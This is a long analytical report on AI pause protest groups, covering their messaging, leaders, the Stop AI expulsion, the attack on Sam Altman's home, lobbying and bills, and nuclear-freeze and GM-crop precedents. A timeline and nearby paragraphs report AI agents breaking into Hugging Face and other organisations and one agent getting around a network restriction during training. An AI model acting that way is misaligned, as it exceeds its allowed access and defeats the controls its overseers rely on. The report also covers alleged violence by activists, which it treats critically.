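Engagious recommends that speakers use several messages in sequence rather than choose one. They would start with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, go on to the Hugging Face attack, then discuss future catastrophe, and finish with specific measures. This seems a sensible default for a talk or a leaflet, and PauseAI's campaign on jobs already partly resembles it. The full sequence is much harder to fit on a placard or into a news report, where a journalist may keep the first part and cut the rest.

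One sequence of messages is also unlikely to suit everyone. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, describes at least six ways people think about AI, each with its own hopes and limits. A volunteer who talks to strangers on the street can ask what worries them before choosing where to start, because someone who is already afraid of losing control of AI doesn't need to hear about AI's water use first.

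## How leaders and their conduct affect reception

In a small protest group, one or two people often set the demand, talk to reporters, settle disputes and decide who has broken the rules. A large charity divides these jobs among many staff and can replace a spokesperson who embarrasses it. This is harder for a group with twenty regular volunteers, so outsiders may judge its whole cause by one person. Holly Elmore has done most of these jobs at PauseAI US, including expelling the future founders of Stop AI and answering reporters' questions after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

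### Who leads the groups

| Leader | Group | Background | Public style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joep Meindertsma | PauseAI (founder) | Software entrepreneur | Talks about the alarm that made him put his job on hold |
| Maxime Fournes | PauseAI (chief executive) | Machine-learning engineer | Defends orderly protest on practical grounds |
| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | Evolutionary biologist | Blunt, with a moral case against the AI companies |
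| Joseph Miller | PauseAI UK | Involved since PauseAI's first protest | Measured, and ready to concede a critic's point |
| Michaël Trazzi | Stop the AI Race | AI researcher, then filmmaker | Urgent and confrontational |
| Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken | Pull the Plug | Film story editor; co-founder of Extinction Rebellion | Lurken appeals to people worried about present harms and to those who fear extinction |

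According to Goldman, Elmore has a doctorate from Harvard and used to work at a think tank on animal welfare. She described her lobbying in Washington as "democratic change through democratic means". She can also be very direct, and said of her break with Stop AI's founders, "I kicked them out".

Miller takes encouragement from the British campaign against slavery. He told Transformer that abolitionists changed the public's mind very quickly, even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish. Campaigners formed their committee in 1787, but Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades. That timescale makes the precedent less encouraging for anyone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

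Trazzi emphasizes urgency much more. In the statement reproduced in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he says he is outside DeepMind's offices "because we are in an emergency". He cites Gandhi's fasts as an inspiration and thinks protesters put pressure on a company by coming back every day and being annoying.

Stop AI's best-known activists have taken greater personal risks. Before his fast outside Anthropic, Guido Reichstadter, a father of two, had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. When he ended the Anthropic fast, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race, UnHerd reports. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail for seven days in August 2026 for helping to chain shut the doors of OpenAI's offices. She had argued that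 she broke the law to prevent a greater harm, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for her, but the jury convicted her. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, she felt "a wave of grief" because she thought the jurors had not understood the danger. They may have understood it and still decided that it did not excuse her actions.

### Whether the speaker matters

None of these leaders is a famous scientist, which is partly why they cite people who are. A trusted source can make an argument more persuasive. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as nuclear-powered submarines, attributing the submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper Pravda for others. Trusted sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. The students seem to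 have remembered the arguments better than their sources.

Scientists sometimes worry that campaigning will damage their authority. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist, who either reported a finding or urged one of several kinds of action. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power plants. This is partly reassuring for a professor who wants to speak at a march, but calling for a pause in AI development might still damage their credibility because, like building nuclear plants, it is a specific and disputed policy.

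People can also hold speakers' own behaviour against them. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that people considered a climate researcher with a large carbon footprint less credible and were less inclined to follow the researcher's advice on saving energy. A campaigner who demands a pause in AI development but writes speeches with the newest chatbot could face the same reaction.

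Insiders have a different advantage when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones, presumably because stronger courts were against his interests. An AI researcher who resigns to warn the public is in a similar position. A chief executive's warning is more ambiguous because it also advertises how powerful the company's product is. In the Engagious focus groups, such warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives.

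Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues surveyed 1,303 American adults about Greta Thunberg, who began her climate protests as a schoolgirl. People who were more familiar with her were more willing to take part in climate action, even after the researchers accounted for general support for climate activism. This was a survey, so familiarity may not have caused the difference.

The evidence closest to AI protest is a 2025 study of messages about AI and energy, which found little difference between a scientist and a journalist as the speaker. People expect both to be well informed, so the result doesn't show that a hunger striker or a retired teacher would do equally well. It does suggest that a group may gain little by adding a professor to its speakers. No published experiment seems to have compared the leaders of AI protest groups.

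### Stop AI's break with Sam Kirchner

In November 2025, Stop AI warned the police and AI companies about Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. Kirchner was 27 and had trained as an electrical engineer. Before starting Stop AI, he had organised protests under the name No AGI, including one with PauseAI US in February 2024. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes him comparing the danger to how people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction.

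Stop AI elected another member, Matthew Hall, as its leader on 28 October. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. On Sunday 16 November the two sides argued over the wording for a demonstration, and Kirchner left the meeting. According to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Another organiser went to hospital with Hall but had not seen the alleged assault.

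WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* and a public statement from Stop AI describe what happened next. The group said Kirchner accepted responsibility for the assault and agreed to acknowledge it publicly. But he had renounced nonviolence, and Hall feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group kept him away from its funds, told the police about its concerns and expelled him.

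Members last had contact with Kirchner on the evening of Thursday 20 November. Early the next morning he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Members then found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, and Techdirt quotes an activist who wrote that Kirchner had left his phone and laptop behind. Stop AI alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

Just before 11 that morning, San Francisco police received an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its employees to stay inside, sent them photographs of the man, and advised them to take off their badges when they left. A senior member of its security team said there was no sign of an active threat, and no attack followed.

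Accounts of the threat differ. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". A police radio recording included a claim that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon when it was last in contact with him. The lockdown and his disappearance are well established, but the assault, the threats and the weapons remain allegations, and Kirchner has not given his account.

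He was still missing in July 2026, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In it, a friend recalls him saying it was "too late" for nonviolence. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera at a press conference before her trial and asked him to get in touch.

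Stop AI was probably right to warn people about Kirchner, though the warning also helped turn a private dispute into national news. The end of its statement was less careful. After telling Kirchner that it cared about him, the group added, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was very inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had feared being attacked.

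Stop AI later had trouble making clear who belonged to it. In April 2026 it said it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter the previous year. But Reichstadter spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group. If reporters who cover the group can't tell who represents it, the public probably can't either.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

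Early on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. He had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was injured.

State prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered gun and damaging property using explosives. The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison, according to an Associated Press report published by Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Investigators say he was carrying a document that warned of "impending extinction" and threatened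 AI executives. According to police, it also called for killing the companies' investors (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, 2026).

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender told the Associated Press (2026) that he had acted because of a mental health crisis and had not wanted to harm anyone. She also said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. The district attorney said there was no evidence of mental illness, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*.

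In June, police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The case against him was still unproven on 8 July, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

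His known links to protest groups were online. PauseAI said he had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of them "ambiguous" but none explicitly calling for violence. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

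These facts show that he spent time in places the groups had set up, but not that either group recruited him, gave him a role or knew what he allegedly planned. Much of the evidence comes from the groups themselves, which have an obvious reason to distance themselves from him. But prosecutors named no organisation in the charges they announced in April.

### Rules on nonviolence

PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers inspect signs before a protest and reject any that someone could read as a threat, including those with pictures of blood or figurative language. They also assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear. The international PauseAI counts property damage as violence and doesn't let volunteers block doors or trespass.

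Stop AI also rules out violence, but it allows obstruction. Its members have drawn on the work of Gene Sharp, a political scientist who catalogued nonviolent tactics, including sit-ins. A nonviolent blockade can still frighten the people inside a building, especially if they remember the lockdown. Since the lockdown, Stop AI has had to do more than PauseAI to convince people that it is committed to nonviolence.

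These rules apply to volunteers, but almost anyone can read a public chat server. Elmore pointed out that Moreno-Gama had posted on the global server, not in PauseAI US's own channels, and had taken no further steps to join. A moderator who bans someone for talking about violence can no longer notice if that person gets worse, and a group that expels a member has the same problem. PauseAI US and Stop AI both protected themselves by expelling Kirchner, but after the second expulsion he had no group left to restrain him.

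Valerie Sizemore, one of five people leading Stop AI by April 2026, thought the attack on Altman's home made nonviolent organising more important because such organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Some activists still want to go further than marching. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that on 2 December, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Pho also notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone who expects a catastrophe can think that drastic tactics would lose the public support needed to prevent it, though some people may take the gap as a sign that advocates don't really believe their own warnings.

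### Whether talk of extinction encourages violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of what she calls AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", though she acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence. On this view, the OpenAI lockdown was an early warning, and people who keep saying that extinction is imminent share some responsibility for what their followers do.

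Mauro Lubrano, who researches anti-technology extremism, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He advises engaging with such groups, since ignored grievances can turn into resentment. He says the Luddites became violent after nobody listened to their concerns about machines that were disrupting their lives.

Transformer compares the AI movement with the climate movement, which has warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is a good reason to doubt that such warnings reliably cause violence. The comparison is imperfect because AI campaigners often describe a sudden catastrophe within years and blame a handful of well-known people. Someone who accepts this might see an attack as self-defence, even though it would leave the other companies and their models in place.

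The cases are too few to settle the question. Many people have heard that AI could cause extinction, and very few of them have been accused of violence. Moreno-Gama's lawyer blames a mental health crisis, and Kirchner's intentions are unknown. People who worry about present harms have also made threats. According to Omni, an unknown attacker fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis in April and left a note reading "no data centres".

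If talk of extinction does encourage violence, protesters aren't the only ones responsible. Kaufmyn has quoted Altman's statement that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". A ban on mentioning extinction would also prevent scientists and executives from warning about a risk that some of them consider real. It seems more reasonable to object to language that suggests violence is the answer. John Sherman, for example, told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with him just over two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

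Many people outside the field reacted to the attack on Altman's home very differently from the protest leaders. Some joked about it on social media or asked where they could donate to a bail fund. To build a larger movement, leaders will have to recruit from a public that includes these people. This is another reason for leaders to state their rules on violence before each event as well as after an attack.

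### Protest leaders and AI safety researchers

Many AI safety researchers work at the companies the protesters target, or want those companies and governments to take their advice. They risk losing that access if officials associate them with a blockade. Anton Leicht warns that a popular movement could lead people to associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Others fear that street protest will make AI safety a partisan issue. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for makers of online videos about AI safety, says people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it works, and protesters can't offer that.

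The protesters have their own reasons for distrust. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, says the climate movement learned long ago not to trust industry. He thinks some AI safety people still treat certain companies as the good guys, although all are in the same race. Critics of the insider approach also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses its safety researchers to look responsible while it builds more powerful models. The researchers can reply that they, unlike the protesters, have persuaded companies to devote a lot of computing power to safety work.

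Some AI safety experts share part of the protesters' criticism. In a survey conducted about two years before the attack, 17 prominent experts commonly complained that the community was too insular and too theoretical. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

Personal conduct can also damage a movement, as it did when PauseAI fell out with Elmore. A protest leader who accuses researchers of helping dangerous companies may be right about some of them but will find it harder to recruit the others as speakers.

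Relations between researchers and protesters are sometimes good. Nate Soares, who had long worked mainly on research, spoke at the San Francisco march in March 2026. Russell testified for Kaufmyn, and the AI researcher David Krueger joined Stop AI's press conference before her trial and urged people to take direct, nonviolent action. He said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". PauseAI US might well have prohibited that wording on placards.

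## What influence protest has had on politicians and companies

No government has paused frontier AI development, so protest groups have to point to smaller results, such as letters that politicians signed, events in parliaments and meetings with lawmakers. These show that some politicians will listen. But a politician can sign a letter and do nothing more, and a company can do what protesters want for its own reasons.

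### What PauseAI can point to

In August 2025, 63 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the UK AI Security Institute examine it. The institute is a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. TIME covered the dispute. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

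This may be the best example so far of an AI company doing what a protest group wanted, but PauseAI UK can't take all the credit. The institute presumably wanted access too and could press for it in private, and bad publicity might have been enough without the signatures. If Google usually gave access to earlier models before releasing them, it may simply have returned to its normal practice. The 63 politicians only asked a company to keep a promise, so PauseAI can't count them as supporters of a pause.

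Several of the MPs who signed later spoke in a December debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on laws. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. This probably affected what some MPs said, although the group hasn't published how many used its text. Its other events in Parliament may have reached fewer people. One person who had talked to Joseph Miller about an October film screening there recalled that only one or two MPs came.

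In February 2026, PauseAI ended a training weekend in Brussels with a public conference at the European Parliament. The speakers included one of the Parliament's vice-presidents, as well as Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the main architects of the EU's AI Act. Benifei argued that the code of practice under the Act could extend to AI systems that companies use internally, and PauseAI hopes to work with him on this. The conference gave the group a useful contact and an idea for a reform, but the reform has not yet happened. Holding the conference at the Parliament is weak evidence of influence, since one sympathetic member can host an event there.

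PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers, but such counts mostly measure effort. Some volunteers' experiences suggest that even a little effort can get a politician's attention. A politician's staffer told an Australian volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, and a single letter from a volunteer in Tasmania led to the offer of a meeting. A chapter could test whether meetings work by randomly choosing which politicians to approach first, then comparing their statements and votes over the following months with those of politicians not yet approached.

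PauseAI UK also lobbies for measures much smaller than a pause, which a government could adopt while companies went on training larger models. It has proposed that the AI Security Institute be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. UK Parliament has published written evidence in favour of a similar change, under which regulators would flag incidents involving AI, and the institute would look for patterns and help warn other essential services. PauseAI UK has also started a campaign to make developers liable for harm from AI, which it considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

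### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, lobbies politicians directly, without relying on mass protest. Its staff write to them, ask for a meeting, explain the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a statement. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, about three people did this work in Britain. They started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved parliaments. About half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

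That assessment is not independent. It comes from members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI, which also commented on a draft, and they disclose these ties. They conclude that the campaign is among the fastest in recent British politics, but their own figures only partly support this.

| Campaign | Signatories | Time | Signatories per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement on superintelligence | 125 at Westminster and in devolved parliaments | 16 months | 7.8, or 5.8 at Westminster |
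| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

About half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories were MPs and the rest were peers, so it recruited about three MPs a month, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. But the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a cause that most voters already supported. Signing a motion for the Big Ask also took less commitment than signing a statement about human extinction. ControlAI's result is impressive mainly because few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

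The Big Ask and the People's Pledge also came closer to changing policy, and both had many supporters among the public. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has not yet tried anything on this scale. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatories. A briefing was far more likely to produce a signature than an email, but emails may do more to convince politicians that voters care, an effect that a count of signatures would miss.

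Some signatories may have needed little persuading. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in which a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. These requests are very close to ControlAI's position, but the peer had been worried about AI since reading a book on it decades earlier. A campaign can still give such a politician useful arguments and allies.

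ControlAI has repeated the method abroad. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, claims that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, and that its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These figures also come from the organisation itself.

The AI industry has much better access to British ministers than ControlAI does. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This comparison understates ControlAI's contact with politicians, because the group concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers, whose meetings don't appear in these records. But ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, so it matters that they hear mostly from companies.

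### From a statement to a bill

The statement that ControlAI's supporters signed called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and deliberately did not call for a ban. The group explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it first raised awareness and built a coalition, then argued for prohibition. Someone who signed the statement may not support a ban.

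The coalition led to proposals for laws. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Eleven other MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes as a last-resort power for a minister to order data centres to shut down in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch.

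On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by displacing or getting around the people in authority. Under the bill, the government would also monitor and restrict the technology and resources needed to build one. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

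The UK government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was "exploring" narrower action on national security. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further without the government's support.

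ControlAI's part in the bill is much easier to trace than the effect of a march, because ControlAI wrote the text and had a working relationship with the MP. Sobel has written that he joined its coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, and he called recent events "an early warning shot". The coalition and the kill-switch amendment both predate the summer's incidents, but the incidents probably helped the ban get more attention than it would have had in spring.

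Protest may have made ControlAI's work easier by keeping the subject in the news, and some politicians may have taken a briefing more seriously because they had seen a march. PauseAI argues that briefings can tell politicians what is possible but can't create the organised public pressure that makes them act. Nobody has shown that protest had any of these effects in this case. It would be easy to ask the people who signed ControlAI's statement whether they had heard of the protests.

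### The American bills

In the United States, the bills to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development were still in committee after the November 2026 elections. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that one of the original sponsors, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wanted both measures at the top of the Democrats' agenda from the first day of the new Congress. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

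Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. If so, companies would have to withdraw products that people rely on, and the bill would then lose support among people who fear only future systems.

President Trump, who opposes binding rules, could also veto a law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a pause, up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin thinks less drastic measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, have a much better chance.

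He also estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash. This gives politicians a reason to act, though Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that local votes on data centres were mostly about bills, noise and infrastructure.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*, he urged a deliberate slowdown and warned that within six to twelve months AI systems might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their training.

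The order of events makes it hard to establish whether protesters helped, though they might reasonably feel that they did, since they had been asking these executives to support a pause for months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Amodei and Hassabis discuss the possibility of slowing down at Davos |
| 28 February and 21 March | Marches in London and San Francisco ask company heads to support a pause |
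| By the summer | More than 1,200 AI company employees sign a petition for a framework that could slow development |
| 11 July | Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its own models broke into three organisations |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
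| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it has paused some of its riskier training for several weeks |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns of extinction |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race marches again in San Francisco |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses more work after an agent gets around a network restriction during training |

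The break-ins are the simplest explanation for the pauses, which could have happened without any protest. Each company stopped work after discovering that its own systems had attacked outsiders. Mondaq reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. The pauses also differed from what the protesters wanted. They covered only some kinds of work, and each company acted alone, without waiting for its competitors to promise the same.

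Pressure from employees could explain more of the essay. AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily get jobs elsewhere, so an executive has to take 1,200 signatures seriously. Coxon resigned only days before Amodei published, although an essay like this may take longer than that to write and get approved.

The companies may also have expected regulation. Sobel had introduced his bill, politicians were asking about the break-ins, and the companies were calling for national and international rules. A company that wants to slow down has good reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, and it may prefer helping to design them to having hostile politicians impose them. Some of this political pressure may have come from campaigners, in which case protest and regulation aren't entirely separate causes.

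The timing suggests that direct protest played a smaller role. The September march can't have influenced an essay that Amodei published five days earlier. His remarks at Davos also came before the year's large marches, though PauseAI had by then been protesting for more than two years. The same events that alarmed the companies also made protest grow, so protest and corporate caution would have risen together in those months even if neither had affected the other.

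Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, credits Coxon's warning with alerting lawmakers to the danger, after a summer of alarming incidents. Miotti heads ControlAI, so he has some reason to overlook rival groups, but he doesn't credit his own organisation's briefings either. A letter to the prime minister from Darren Jones, a Labour MP, fits Miotti's account. Jones wrote it after the insiders' warnings and argued that governments had to step in whether or not the warnings were genuine.

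Protest may still have worked slowly and indirectly. Groups had spent three years making the word "pause" familiar, and Stop the AI Race had asked executives for a specific promise. Some employees had seen protesters outside their offices or joined them. When the incidents came, these people already had a word for what they wanted. This explanation is plausible, but a movement could claim the same about almost any success.

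### What would show that protest contributed

Protest could have made a pause more likely without being the reason it happened. Suppose that after the Hugging Face attack, the chance that OpenAI would pause some training was 85%, and that it would have been 80% if nobody had ever protested. If protest never makes a pause less likely, the chance that the pause would not have happened without it is 5 in 85, or about 6%. If the chances of a pause were instead 40% with protest and 20% without, the result would be 50%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the attack was so serious that the first example seems closer to the truth.

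The best evidence would be internal company records, such as emails, board papers or messages from July and August, which might show that executives discussed protests when they decided to stop training. Former employees could describe any such discussions, and a lawsuit or official investigation could force companies to release documents. Detailed records of the decision that never mentioned protesters would be evidence against a direct effect.

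Researchers could also ask the employees who signed the petition when they first considered a slowdown and what changed their minds. Some would understate the protesters' influence, because people like to think they reached their views by themselves. Researchers could therefore check the answers against messages and posts the employees wrote before the summer.

Comparing companies could help a little in judging whether protest slowed them down. Mondaq reports that Meta also disclosed incidents involving its models. If companies with similar incidents slowed down by similar amounts regardless of how often protesters visited them, protest probably mattered little. But there are only a few leading companies, and they differ in many other ways, including how much their founders already worried about AI.

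The effect of protest is easier to see when no other major events are happening. The letter to Google DeepMind is therefore a better test than the autumn of 2026, because it concerned one promise and the company faced no comparable crisis. PauseAI UK could repeat the test by making another specific request, recording in advance what the company intends to do, and seeing whether those plans change.

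### The American nuclear freeze

Protesters against nuclear weapons called for something similar to an AI pause in the 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. As in most proposals for an AI pause, neither side would have to go first or give up what it already had.

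The demand for a nuclear freeze was simple enough to put on a ballot. Arms control specialists had argued over numbers of warheads, but anyone could say whether both countries should stop building them. In November 1980, voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts approved the freeze, which won in most of the towns there that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. More than 150 Vermont towns backed it at their meetings in March 1982. That June, perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York. In the autumn, ten states held votes on the freeze, and only Arizona rejected it.

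Congress was less enthusiastic. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. It passed a resolution by 278 to 149 the following May, but only after amending it. One amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution did not bind the president. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the new MX missile, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze by 58 to 40.

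The nuclear freeze movement grew quickly because its demand was narrow, but this also let politicians support it with little political risk. A member of Congress could vote for the freeze to please constituents and then for the MX missile to avoid looking weak. Reagan argued that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage, and proposed reducing weapons instead. In 1983 he promised a defence against missiles, which appealed to some of the same fears as the freeze. Walter Mondale endorsed the freeze when he ran against Reagan in 1984 and lost 49 states. The movement shrank, and its main organisation merged with an older peace group in 1987.

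Historians and political scientists disagree about what the nuclear freeze movement achieved. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits protesters in America and abroad with pushing Reagan towards arms control. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, found that public pressure helped bring the Reagan administration into talks on long-range weapons in 1982. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or to Reagan's military build-up. The sociologist David Meyer argued that the politicians who took up the freeze also weakened it. America and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987, but neither had adopted the freeze.

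Most of this is discouraging for AI protesters. The nuclear freeze movement had a simple demand, crowds a thousand times larger than PauseAI's and victories in nine states, but it did not stop the weapons programmes. A freeze needed the agreement of only one foreign government, and satellites could count many of the missiles. An AI pause would need several companies and countries to join, and computers are easier to hide than missile silos.

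PauseAI UK has described a possible future in which an AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations on a pause. A reader put the chance of this at 0.5% by multiplying three rough guesses: a 50% chance that PauseAI UK's protests keep growing, a 10% chance of a large enough disaster, and a 10% chance that the government then acts. The last guess is probably too low, because a disaster large enough to produce the crowd would also put pressure on the government by itself. For a march of that size alone, 10% seems fair. About a million people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

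### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe stopped the technology for several years. In 2023, the researcher Charlie Harrison studied their campaign to see what AI protesters could learn from it. He read the historical literature and surveyed six expert historians. He disclosed that he had joined several AI protests himself.

In the mid-1980s most Europeans didn't know what GM technology was, and their governments barely regulated it. In March 1996 the British beef industry was in crisis over mad cow disease, and the first GM crops arrived in Europe. Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Neither the disease nor Dolly had much to do with GM food, but news coverage became more hostile, and between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

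The campaigners then won one decision at a time. Several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients in March 1998. Other large chains had followed by spring 1999. Activists also destroyed test crops, which made trials more expensive, and the number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

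In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block new approvals of GM products until Europe had stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. Together they had enough votes. The EU never passed a law banning GM crops, but it stopped approving new ones, which had almost the same effect. Companies facing different rules in each country then had a reason to accept stricter rules for all of Europe.

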